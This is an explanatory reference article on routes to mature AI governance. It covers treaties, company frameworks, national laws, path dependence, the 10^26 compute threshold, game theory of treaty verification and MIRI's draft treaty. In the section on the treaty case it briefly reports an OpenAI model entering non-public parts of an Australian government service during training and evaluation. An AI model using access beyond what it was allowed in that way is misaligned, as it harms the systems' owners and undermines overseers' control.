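# Routes to mature AI governance and how each depends on earlier institutional choices

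## What the routes are and what mature governance would require

AI governance consists of the laws, norms, institutions and company practices that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* defines it broadly to include local and global arrangements, and future systems as well as present ones. As of December 2026, much of this governance exists, but it is fragmented. The European Union has a comprehensive statute, China has a growing series of narrower rules, and the United States has state laws and presidential orders. The largest developers also have their own safety policies.

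People who want mature AI governance disagree about how to reach it. Governance is mature, roughly, when its rules apply to the main developers and hold. A route is a sequence of institutional steps that could lead there. The sequence may matter as much as the destination because of path dependence, in which earlier choices make some later choices easier or more likely and others harder.

### Who must be governed

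Few organisations build the most capable systems. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, counts 95 "notable" models released in 2025. Organisations in the United States produced 50, those in China 30 and those in South Korea five. Companies working alone made 87 and universities working alone made one. OpenAI led with 19, followed by Google with 12 and the Chinese firm Alibaba with 11. The dataset is hand-picked, and "notable" is a looser category than "frontier model", the usual term for a model among the most capable at a given time. Fewer organisations are therefore at the frontier than these figures suggest.

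Deployers far outnumber developers. They include banks, hospitals, software firms and public agencies that build products or make decisions with someone else's model. Developers offered 45 of the 95 models through an interface that lets customers send requests over the internet while the model stays on the developer's machines. Others published the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) point out in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that using a model takes far less computing power than training one. Even the most advanced systems can therefore spread to many firms and states. A rule aimed at developers can address a dangerous capability early, but it will not settle how deployers use a model, such as when a bank uses one to refuse a loan.

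Private ownership makes the regulator's job harder. Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, contrasts AI with the internet, whose basic protocols came out of publicly funded research, so the American state kept some influence over the foundations after business moved in. Private firms built the foundations of modern AI with private capital, and governments lost influence over the technology and the ability to see where it was going. Stanford HAI's figures support the point about visibility, since developers released 80 of the 95 models without their training code. But governments can still regulate technology they don't own. Kim's counterexample is genetically modified crops, where governments owned little of the technology but decided which organisms could enter the food supply and who had to show that they were safe.

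### The instruments

Lawyers distinguish binding rules, called hard law, from non-binding ones, called soft law. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a taxonomy of AI regulation, warns that the word "regulation" now covers both. The British government has used it for an approach with no binding requirements, and the EU uses it for a statute with fines. A public that mistakes soft law for hard law will think it is better protected than it is.

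A treaty binds only the states that ratify it, and usually only after enough have done so. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with a wider membership than the EU, opened the first binding international agreement on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. According to the European law journal eucrim, the agreement needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, to enter into force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 20 states and the EU as signatories, including the United States but not China. The only ratification it records is the EU's, which the Council of Europe (2026) dates to 15 May 2026.

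Legislatures pass statutes, which stay in force until a legislature changes them or a court strikes them down. Examples include the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, which places risk-reduction duties on large AI developers. Executive orders are quicker to issue and to revoke. President Biden's 2023 order required developers of advanced systems to report the computing power used in training. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, on the first day of his second term.

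Technical standards are detailed specifications written by expert bodies. They are usually voluntary until a law refers to them. The AI Act relies on standards from the European bodies CEN and CENELEC. Because those standards were running late, the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the Act's rules for high-risk systems, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028, according to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*.

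Company policy is the least binding instrument. Its main form is the frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each one triggers. The developer can rewrite the framework unless a law or contract gives it force.

### The five routes

On the treaty route, states first agree on common limits or standards for advanced AI and on how to verify that each party is complying. They then bring their national laws into line with the agreement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cautions that the leading proposals depend on technical tools, such as meters built into chips, that are not yet good enough for the purpose.

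Industry-led governance starts with the developers, who know their systems best and can change a policy in weeks. Safety frameworks and shared testing methods become expected practice across the sector, and customers, insurers and eventually governments then hold firms to them.

A country that builds its law step by step regulates one problem at a time, mostly through agencies it already has, and adds new rules on top of old ones. China is the clearest case. Between 2022 and 2023 it issued separate rules for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI services, but no national law addressed AI until an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026. American states have also legislated piece by piece, while the White House has pressed for preemption, in which federal law overrides state law.

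The comprehensive route relies on one large jurisdiction passing a single broad law whose rules then spread to other countries. Firms may apply the rules worldwide because one product is cheaper to maintain than several, or other governments may copy the text. Scholars call this the Brussels effect when the law is European, and the EU's AI Act is the obvious candidate.

Under the network route, no single body is in charge. Regulators, government testing institutes, standards bodies and international organisations each govern a part of AI and learn to rely on one another's work. Political scientists call this arrangement a regime complex. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds the idea in the literature both as a prediction that AI governance will be fragmented and as a proposal to build a hybrid deliberately from the useful parts of existing bodies. Someone who accepts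 the prediction may still think the result would be bad.

On paper, these routes combine easily. Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify states. Member states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting specialised chips to those countries. The treaty would work only through national law, because national regulators would supervise firms and certification might require states to legislate the import bans. Belfield's proposal, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* summarises, goes further and joins four parts: national rules scaled to computing power, an international agency, an agreement on chips, and a partnership between allied governments and companies. The EU already combines a treaty with its own law on a small scale. When it ratified the Council of Europe convention,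 it declared that it would apply the convention's principles to private firms through the AI Act.

The dispute is mostly about which route should lead and the order of the steps. If a treaty comes first, states agree on standards before many of them have agencies able to apply them. If national law comes first, the agencies exist, but each may be reluctant to give up its own definitions and thresholds by the time negotiators meet. Trager and colleagues would pursue both at once, with countries building regulatory capacity while a summit sets a six-month deadline for agreeing on the structure of the international regime. They would also let a small group of states begin without the rest.

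### Five tests of maturity

No treaty or standards body has settled what mature AI governance is. The working definition here is this reference's own and consists of five tests:

- Coverage: the rules apply to the main developers, wherever they are based.
- Checking: someone other than the developer can find out whether it complies.
- Enforcement: a breach has consequences that the developer cannot waive.
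- Revision: the rules can change with the technology without a fresh start each time.
- Acceptance: governments, firms and the public regard the rules as legitimate enough to follow when following them is inconvenient.

An arrangement can meet some of these requirements and not others. A company policy is easy to revise but hard to enforce. A treaty that every government has signed may contain nothing an inspector could check.

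Civil aviation safety is an example of a system that passes. In 1944, governments signed the Chicago Convention, which created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a United Nations agency. ICAO's members agree on common standards, and each state writes them into national law and licenses its own pilots and airlines. ICAO audits the states, not the airlines. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes how the international bodies for shipping and for combating money laundering monitor governments in a similar way.

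ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024, says the programme has audited 187 of 193 member states since it began in 1999. The six it has not audited are Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu and Yemen.

Auditors check states against a standard list of questions, 790 in the edition they used in those years. A state's score, its "effective implementation", is the percentage of applicable questions with satisfactory answers. Where the evidence falls short, ICAO issues a finding, which stays open until the state corrects the fault and ICAO verifies the correction. The average score rose from 62.47 per cent to 68.67 per cent between 2014 and 2024.

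States are responsible for enforcement, which is the weak spot. Many governments are better at writing the rules than at acting on them. States average 78.3 per cent on having an adequate aviation law, but 57.1 per cent on resolving the safety problems they find. Pressure from other countries helps to some extent, since they can shut out badly supervised carriers, as the EU does with its list of banned airlines.

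ICAO revises its standards regularly and published a new set of audit questions in 2024, but a third of its members struggle to update their own regulations in time. Member states still accept the audit programme. Their assembly endorsed it again in 2019, and governments continue to admit auditors who may embarrass them, though they had ten visits and other activities postponed in the three years.

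Aviation passes, then, with an average audit score below 70 per cent. It is harder to say how much the audits themselves have improved safety. Fatal accidents have fallen well below the number that ICAO projects from the best accident rate of 1975 to 1999, but ICAO credits better technology and other measures as well as the audits, and the comparison cannot separate their effects. Between successive audits over ten years, states' scores rose in 50 cases and fell in 39. The audits did not begin until 55 years after the convention, following a rise in accidents in the late 1980s and the 1990s.

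This design may not transfer to AI. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) points to how aviation and shipping combine common standards, oversight, accident investigation and audits, but concludes that AI governance cannot simply replicate existing institutions. One reason, according to Kim, is that aerospace had a recognisable endpoint around which institutions could organise, whereas nobody yet knows what AI will become. This difference matters most for revision, which in aviation can take years without much harm.

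Some authors would ask for more than five tests. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* includes public and stakeholder consultation among the measures it uses to compare AI laws, so a list of tests based on it would presumably include democratic participation. Trager and colleagues stress fairness between countries, since every country has a stake in AI and many have no meaningful say in how it is governed. The acceptance test captures these concerns only in part. A few powerful states could impose rules that pass all five tests while most of the world goes along because it has little choice.

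### Timeline, 2019 to December 2026

- May 2019: The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopts its AI Principles.
- November 2023: Governments meeting in Britain issue the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety.
- June 2024: The European Union adopts the AI Act.
- 5 September 2024: The Council of Europe opens its AI convention for signature.
- September 2025: California enacts SB 53.
- December 2025: President Trump signs Executive Order 14365, which directs officials to challenge state AI laws.
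- 1 January 2026: China's amended Cybersecurity Law, with its first provisions on AI, takes effect.
- 2 August 2026: Enforcement of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models begins.
- 26 September 2026: The United States and China announce a channel for AI incidents, as reported by Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*.
- 19 November 2026: The two presidents' opposing positions make the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

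## How an early institutional choice constrains later ones

The order in which governments and companies act matters only if early steps are hard to undo or change what anyone can do next. Social scientists use the term "path dependence" for two claims about this, one much stronger than the other.

The weak claim about path dependence is that what happened earlier affects what can happen later. Pierson (2000) finds this true but not very helpful in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, the article that did most to bring the idea from economics into political science. The claim still has some content, as an example Pierson borrows from the sociologist Andrew Abbott shows. A group that organises 40 per cent of its potential members is in a very different position if it used to organise all of them than if it used to organise a tenth.

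The strong claim is that several lasting outcomes were possible at the start, and that small or accidental early events determined which one occurred. The political scientist Margaret Levi, whose narrower definition Pierson adopts, emphasizes how hard it is to change course. Once a country has started in one direction, she writes, "the costs of reversal are very high". She compares this to climbing a tree, where a climber can move from one branch to another but usually stays on the branch where the climb began. This happens through increasing returns, meaning that each use of an arrangement makes the next use more attractive.

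The warning that the wrong national law today will put a treaty out of reach depends on the strong claim, that early choices can rule out later ones. The weak claim, that early choices influence later ones, supports only the prediction that the treaty will look different.

### Keyboards and urns

The economist Paul David gave the standard example in a 1985 essay, *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. Typists learned the QWERTY keyboard because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew them. Nobody gained by switching to another layout on their own.

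W. Brian Arthur, another economist, turned the story into a model. Two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive one at a time in random order. Half prefer A on its merits and half prefer B, in each case by 10 points, and every earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 point to its value for the next person. While the two are close, people pick their favourite. Once A is more than ten adopters ahead, even people who prefer B choose A, so its lead keeps growing. Which technology wins depends on the order in which people happen to arrive.

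The Pólya urn, which Pierson takes over from Arthur, is simpler still. Put one red and one blue ball in an urn. Draw one at random, put it back with another of the same colour, and repeat. The chance that the first four draws are all red is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 = 1/5.

Four blues are equally likely, so the first four draws all match with probability 2/5. Four tosses of a fair coin all match with probability 1/8.

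In a Pólya urn that starts with one red ball and one black ball, each ball drawn is returned along with another of the same colour. One red draw at the start raises the probability that red will be the long-run majority from 1/2 to 3/4, and four red draws raise it to 31/32. Later draws change the shares much less. Adding a red ball at the first draw moves red's share from 50 to 67 per cent, while adding one to an urn with fifty of each colour moves it to about 50.5. Tosses of a fair coin, by contrast, are independent, so the long-run share of heads tends to one half however the first tosses fall.

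So the share of red settles at a level nobody can predict beforehand, and early accidents don't cancel out. Nothing in the procedure favours the better colour. Arthur's list of the features of increasing returns includes the possibility that the process may settle on an option with lower long-run pay-offs than one it left behind.

The urn model fits politics imperfectly because it can settle on any mixture of colours, whereas Pierson suspects that most social processes have only a few possible stable outcomes, which is closer to Arthur's model of adopters. Kathleen Thelen, a political scientist who studies how institutions change, objects more seriously that explanations based on the keyboard example are too contingent at the beginning and too deterministic afterwards. Legislators choose for reasons, not at random, and the people who lose the first decision usually keep contesting it.

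### When a better rule is not worth the change

Suppose a regulator inherits a rule and knows of a better one. A simple decision rule, with invented numbers and purely for illustration, is to keep the inherited arrangement if

yearly gain × useful years < cost of switching.

Suppose a better rule would bring a gain of 10 a year, but switching to it would cost 60. The regulator should switch only if the new rule would stay useful for more than six years. If it would stay useful for only five, it would bring 50, and an official who kept the worse rule would be making the right decision, without being foolish or corrupt. The switching cost that justifies this decision exists only because someone adopted the worse rule earlier.

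When technology changes quickly, a new rule stays useful for less time. If developers change their methods so often that a new rule would last only three years, it is worth 30, which is too little to justify replacing the old rule, so the regulator keeps a rule that everyone knows is worse. The same may happen the next time a change is considered, and a series of individually sensible refusals can leave a very old rule in force.

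Rapid technical change can also favour switching, because the old rule is becoming outdated too. Suppose the new rule is better by 10 in the first year, 20 in the second and 30 in the third. The gain then reaches 60 within three years, and the switch breaks even in half the time. Which effect is larger depends on whether the new rule ages more slowly than the old one. A duty to test for a named danger will probably outlast a rule that lists the kinds of system in use this year. There is also a case for lowering the cost of switching. If an agency can change a number by regulation at a cost of 5, instead of waiting for a new statute at a cost of 60, the first year's gain of 10 is enough to justify the change.

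Legislators who have not yet adopted any rule face a related dilemma. According to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of how California is implementing its frontier AI law SB 53, acting early risks entrenching policies that don't work, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. Such a law may be worth having even if its own rules are useful for only a few years.

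The calculation leaves out discounting and uncertainty, and it assumes that the same person bears the burden of a change and gets the benefit, which is rare in politics. A minister who expects to leave office in two years may count only the benefits from those two years. Firms would have to redo their paperwork for a change that benefits the public. Lock-in therefore depends on how much burden the people who can change a rule will accept, which can be much less than the change is worth to everyone together.

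### What raises the cost of leaving

Arthur traced increasing returns in technology to four conditions: high set-up costs, learning through use, the benefits of doing what others do, and people's bets on the likely winner. The economic historian Douglass North argued that institutions meet all four. Pierson agrees and adds political power, since whoever holds authority can use it to rewrite the rules in their own favour.

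A government institute for testing AI has large set-up costs, because it needs secure computers, specialists and working arrangements with developers before it can test anything. After that, giving it another task is cheaper than founding a second body. Its staff also get better with practice, and some of their skill would lose its value if the law began to regulate something else. Pierson argues that such investments affect later choices because they still yield benefits each year, while any rival arrangement would need large new investments before it yielded as much. This answers an objection economists might raise, that money already spent should not affect a decision about the future.

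A developer that has built its records and review procedures around one state's statute has a reason to want the next state to copy it, even if the developer lobbied against the original. Definitions spread in this way. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that compliance will become steadily harder if five or ten more states write their own definitions of a frontier model, and it suggests aligning definitions with common national and international standards. That is sensible advice, but shared definitions are also AI law's closest parallel to the QWERTY keyboard, because each copy makes the next more attractive whether or not the definition is any good.

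People also come to depend on rules. California recently enacted SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says state agencies are to fast-track both. If an auditing trade develops because of these laws, its members will presumably oppose repeal, and they will know more about the subject than most legislators.

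Markets have correctives that politics mostly lacks. A badly run firm loses customers to a better one, but a regulator seldom has a competitor. Voters can rarely connect a poor result with the clause that caused it, and in most legislatures, passing a change is harder than doing nothing. Pierson cites Theda Skocpol's study of American voluntary associations that had at some time enrolled more than one per cent of the population (half that for single-sex groups). Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that mark for at least fifty years. The count shows that persistence is common among large associations, but not why any one of them persisted.

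Before most of the present AI institutions existed, Stix (2021) argued in *Foundations for the Future* that new ones would "constrain or catalyse" later governance. They constrain it because established bodies are difficult to change, and large international ones adapt slowly to new concerns. They can catalyse it because governments surprised by events turn to the organisations and legal texts they already have, which is quicker than creating new ones. A decision not to found an institution therefore also has lasting effects, because governments will not have that institution to use when events surprise them.

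Stix asks founders to think about an institution's purpose, membership and capacity. For example, a body that coordinates policy among a few like-minded states can agree quickly, but it will amplify its members' shared interests and may overlook everyone else's. If governments later wanted that body to host a worldwide agreement, its founding membership would be an obstacle. Stix draws on research about older institutions, so its application to AI was a forecast. Stix also says that where an existing body is unsuitable, building a new one beside it may be quicker and cheaper, which is a reason to doubt that early choices constrain later ones very tightly.

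### Change without a break

An early event can also matter by provoking resistance. James Mahoney, in *Path Dependence in Historical Sociology* (2000), distinguishes self-reinforcing sequences from reactive ones, in which each event responds to the one before and the chain may end far from where it was first heading. California's legislation on frontier models partly fits the reactive pattern. In September 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and asked a group of experts for advice. Their report shaped SB 53, a less strict bill that he signed a year later. The vetoed bill thus influenced the later law, but Mahoney also requires each step after the accidental start to follow almost inevitably from the last, and Newsom could have vetoed SB 1047 and done nothing more.

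Institutions can also change a great deal while appearing to stay the same. Mahoney and Thelen's *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010) describes how. In layering, reformers add new rules on top of old ones, as governments did when they kept the Chicago Convention and added ICAO's audit programme to check compliance. In conversion, officials put an existing institution or legal power to a new purpose. In 2023, for example, the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to support mobilisation for the Korean War, to make AI developers report on their training runs.

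Which of these happens depends, on this account, on how easily defenders of the old rule can block change and how much room officials have to reinterpret it. Reformers tend to layer new rules on the old one when its defenders are strong and its text leaves little room, and to convert it when its defenders are weak and its text is loose. Layering leaves the old rule's faults and supporters in place, although enough layers may eventually make the rule unimportant. Conversion is fast, but officials can use an old power only as far as it can plausibly be reinterpreted, and a court may decide that they have gone too far.

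Mahoney and Thelen also describe drift, in which a rule stays the same but its effect changes because the world around it has changed. Drift is a particular danger for AI law, where a legislature can lose control of what a rule does by not updating it.

### How common is harmful lock-in?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that much of this is a problem. They questioned the evidence that any rival keyboard was faster than QWERTY, and in 1995 they generalized the objection. An inherited arrangement may be no worse than its rivals. Or it may be worse in a way that nobody could have known at the time, in which case it is odd to call the choice inefficient. An economist would be troubled by an arrangement that people could feasibly have improved on, given what they knew, but didn't. They think such cases are rare in markets because whoever owns the better technology can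 profit from its later success, so investors will fund it through early losses and patents will protect the return.

Pierson concedes that the argument has considerable merit for firms choosing between products. But it assumes that property rights, patents and capital markets already exist, and these are institutions that somebody had to build. Nobody can patent a well-designed regulator or raise venture capital against its future benefits. Pierson adds that a social scientist may want to explain why a country ended up where it did even if no one could have done better at the time.

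The reply shows that politics lacks the market's safeguards, but not that harmful lock-in is common. Showing that would require evidence, case by case, that a better arrangement existed. Such evidence is hard to collect for laws because they have no price and people disagree about their purpose.

There is a further risk, which is to see path dependence wherever something has lasted. A rule may survive because it is still the best one on offer, or because the people who wanted it at the beginning still want it and are still powerful. In neither case has the early choice done any work. From here on, a claim of path dependence has to meet three conditions:

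- An alternative was available when people made the early choice.
- The early choice was not inevitable, so that with modest differences in events or people it could have gone the other way.
- An identifiable mechanism keeps the arrangement in place, and would do so even if the original reason for it disappeared.

An arrangement that meets all three conditions may still be a good one, and the burden of leaving it may be small enough to accept. Lock-in also requires that the people able to change the arrangement will not accept that burden.

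### The training-compute threshold

Laws on frontier models need to define which models they cover. Most use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations performed to train a model, as a stand-in for how capable and dangerous the model might be. In the United States, the usual threshold is 10^26 operations.

The 10^26 threshold entered American policy as a placeholder in President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order told the Commerce Department to define which models developers had to report and to keep the definition up to date. The threshold would apply until the department issued its own definition. By the time President Trump revoked the order, others had already adopted the figure.

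| Instrument | Line | What else counts | Who can change the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 (revoked) | 10^26 | Lower line for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Commerce Department |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | The Commission can also designate models below the line | European Commission |
| California SB 1047, 2024 (vetoed) | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | A state agency, yearly from 2027 |
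| California SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Legislature, after yearly advice |

The federal government used 10^26 again in the AI Diffusion Framework, an export-control rule. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes the rule's "controlled models". The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts three states with frontier-AI laws: California, New York and Illinois. The bill New York legislators passed in 2025 used California's number alongside a test of training cost, and a 2026 draft in the House of Representatives also used that number.

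Legislators added to the compute test without replacing it, the kind of layering Mahoney and Thelen would expect. A July 2025 California Assembly analysis describes an amendment to SB 53 that added a $100 million revenue test to the compute test, to spare small companies. The enacted version raised the revenue threshold to $500 million. SB 53 also counts the computing power used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

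In 2025, forecasters worried mainly that fixed thresholds would cover too many models. Kumar and Manning estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, concluded that regulators would have to handle large numbers of models or raise their thresholds over time.

On 4 December 2026, however, Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the leading American developer Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes training after the first stage, which SB 53 also counts. A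 commenter on the post notes that the largest Claude models may still exceed the threshold.

Our World in Data gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the highest training compute estimate of any model, about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and estimates that training compute for notable models has grown roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010. While the largest training runs are growing, better methods are getting frontier performance out of smaller ones. A single compute threshold will therefore catch some unremarkable models and miss some very capable ones. Raising it would miss more of the capable models, and lowering it would catch more of the unremarkable ones.

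In California the immediate damage is limited, because a company that has trained even one model above the threshold is a "frontier developer" under SB 53 and keeps its company-wide duties. But according to the National Law Review, the duty to publish a transparency report applies when such a company deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, so a strong model below the threshold doesn't trigger it. A company whose models all stayed below the threshold would escape the law altogether. Nobody amended the law to create these gaps, so they are a case of drift, although Mahoney and Thelen associate drift with rules that leave officials room for interpretation, and a numerical threshold leaves almost none.

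The number may persist because of lock-in or because nobody has agreed on a better measure. The first of the three conditions is almost certainly met, since alternatives existed. Reason Foundation notes that Michigan's House Bill 4668 uses spending instead of compute, covering organisations that spent at least $100 million over the past year, with at least $5 million of it going to one model. Kumar and Manning considered a threshold that moves with the largest training run to date. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have had an agency update the definition by regulation every year, which is much easier than passing a new statute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) also advised regulators to update their thresholds and add other metrics, and LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) said that numerical thresholds were particularly likely to become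 obsolete.

The second condition distinguishes the threshold of 10^26 operations from the choice of compute as the measure. EU negotiators settled on a threshold ten times lower within weeks of Biden's order, so the technology did not dictate the number. The choice of compute was much less accidental. In reviewing SB 53's definitions, the California Department of Technology must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute does well on the first two. A developer can plan the number of operations in advance, but can test a model's abilities only once the model exists. A threshold that changed over time would depend on information that rival developers keep secret.

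Compute is hard for outsiders to verify. About half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, and Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude had typically been too high. The main new alternative is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies use it to set common limits. Kaplan welcomed the idea but objected that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game and that using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

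Copying is one way an early choice constrains later ones, and California has partly written it into law. The state's yearly recommendations, due from 1 January 2027 according to State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, must help the definitions reflect "widely accepted national and international standards". The more states adopt the 10^26 threshold, the more it looks like such a standard. The threshold has also stayed in use after the order that introduced it ended, so the simplest explanation, its first sponsor's support, can't explain why it persists. But moving to a different threshold looks fairly easy, since no developer has built a data centre around this one and a legislature could change it in one line.

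The evidence therefore supports mild path dependence for the number 10^26, but not lock-in. Compute itself seems to remain the measure mostly because there is no agreed replacement. California may soon provide a better test. The state's November 2026 recommendations already propose baseline standards for all AI companies, which would make the threshold less important. If the Department of Technology advises a different definition and legislators adopt it, the number was never locked in. If they agree that the number no longer fits but keep it because other states use it, the case for lock-in becomes much stronger.

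## The case for a binding international treaty

A legislature can easily change the compute threshold in its law, but the law still binds only the developers it can reach. Supporters of a binding treaty argue that the worst harms from advanced AI would cross borders, and that a state that restrains its own developers will fear losing a race to one that doesn't. They argue that only verifiable obligations on both states would remove that fear.

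Harm has already crossed borders on a small scale. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during internal training and evaluation (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, but Australia had little control over how the American company contained its model. Even Leicht, a critic of the treaty route, accepts in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that national measures alone are unlikely to deal with races between states or the misuse of openly published models.

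The heads of two leading developers raised the argument about races at the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the Council that "no nation can manage this alone". Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for fast, shared incident reporting, and added that his company had slowed its own work before and would again. Roytburg remarks that such slowdowns undercut the industry's usual claim to be stuck in a race. They do so only a little, because a company that can end its slowdown whenever a rival gets close gives up much less than one that commits itself to staying behind.

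### Why a promise is not enough

Suppose two countries, A and B, each decide whether to restrain development of the most powerful AI or race to build it. The numbers below are invented. A's result comes first, and higher numbers are better.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Racing gets A 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. So A races whatever B does, B reasons the same way, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Signing a promise doesn't help, because it doesn't change these payoffs.

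Now add inspectors who catch a cheat with probability *p*, early enough for the other country to start racing too, so that both get 1. A country that cheats on a restrained partner can then expect

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 4 = 4 − 3*p*,

which is less than 3 once *p* is above one third. No court or fine comes into this. The only penalty is that the partner stops holding back. The partner, for its part, can expect *p* instead of 0, since it no longer sits still while the other pulls away. With *p* at one half, the table becomes:

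| | B restrains | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0.5, 2.5 |
| **A cheats** | 2.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

Restraint is now the best answer to restraint, but racing is still the best answer to racing. Inspection can therefore hold an agreement together without being able to start one. Each country needs some confidence that the other will comply. If *q* is the probability it gives to that, restraint pays when

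*q* > (1 − *p*) / 2*p*.

If inspectors catch half of all cheating, a government must think the other side is more likely than not to comply before a treaty is worth joining, but if they catch 90 per cent, a 6 per cent chance of compliance is enough. Treaty supporters' best answer to the objection that Washington and Beijing don't trust each other is that good inspection can replace most of that trust.

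Much depends on the 4, however. A government that values winning at 10 will be tempted to cheat unless inspectors catch at least 78 per cent of violations. One that thinks a race does no harm sees no dilemma and has nothing to negotiate. A government that believes superintelligent AI would kill everyone, no matter who built it, values winning less than mutual restraint and has no temptation to cheat. Its difficulty would be persuading the other side of the danger. Much of the disagreement about treaties is about which of these tables describes the situation governments face.

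### What a full draft contains

Any treaty has to settle who joins, what members must do, how compliance is checked, what happens after a breach and how the terms can change. In November 2025 the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants to halt work towards superintelligence, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a complete draft treaty with provisions on all five.

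The United States and China would lead a coalition that other states could join. Members would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, and any further training of an existing model above 10^23. They would have to declare and monitor runs of 10^22 or more. The ban's main limit is one hundredth of California's threshold and one tenth of the EU's. By the estimate in the previous section, GPT-6 Astra took more than 900 times as much computing power as the draft would permit. People could keep using existing models that are safe, but developers could not repeat the training runs that produced the strongest of them.

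As a first step in verification, the draft would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to be in a registered, monitored facility. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. At this rate, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so a cluster small enough to escape registration is too slow to break the ban in any useful time. The same cluster could reach 10^22 in under three weeks, so the draft's upper limit is much easier to enforce than its lower one.

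A cap on computing power becomes less effective as methods improve, as Kaplan's disclosure about the Claude models suggests. MIRI's draft therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This ban is the draft's weakest part, because a better training method may be a few pages of mathematics that a researcher can keep at home, which is much harder to detect than a data centre. Enforcing it would depend more on whistleblowers and intelligence work than on counting anything.

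Under the draft treaty, if a state breaks the limits, or stays outside and races, members could respond with escalating measures, up to disabling its hardware. That makes the draft far harsher than the payoff table requires, and harder to sign. Its amendment procedure is more attractive, because a technical body could update outdated thresholds without a new treaty.

MIRI's team concedes that there is no political will for such an agreement. A more specific objection is that software is hard to inspect. A state can copy model weights, which are files, without leaving a gap in any inventory. An inspector may also need access to developers' most closely guarded secrets to learn what a training run is for. Supporters reply that a treaty can treat software as out of reach and control chips instead. That works for limits on training if someone can tell what registered chips are doing, but the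 tools for this are not yet good enough. It hardly works for limits on how a government uses a model it already has.

### Three designs

Few treaty proposals are as complete as MIRI's. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, found 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorted them into seven types by function. Three designs matter most for a binding agreement.

| | Framework convention with later protocols | Inspection agency | Narrow US–China agreement |
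|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | As many states as will sign | Most states, including every developer's home state | Two at first |
| Opening obligations | General principles | Declarations of chips and training runs, and limits on both | One or two specific promises |
| Checking | States report on themselves | Inspectors visit sites | Each side's own intelligence, plus any access the two exchange |
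| After a breach | Parties discuss it | The agency informs its members, who decide on penalties | The other side stops complying |
| Amendment | A new protocol, for those who ratify it | The agency's board updates technical rules | The two governments renegotiate |

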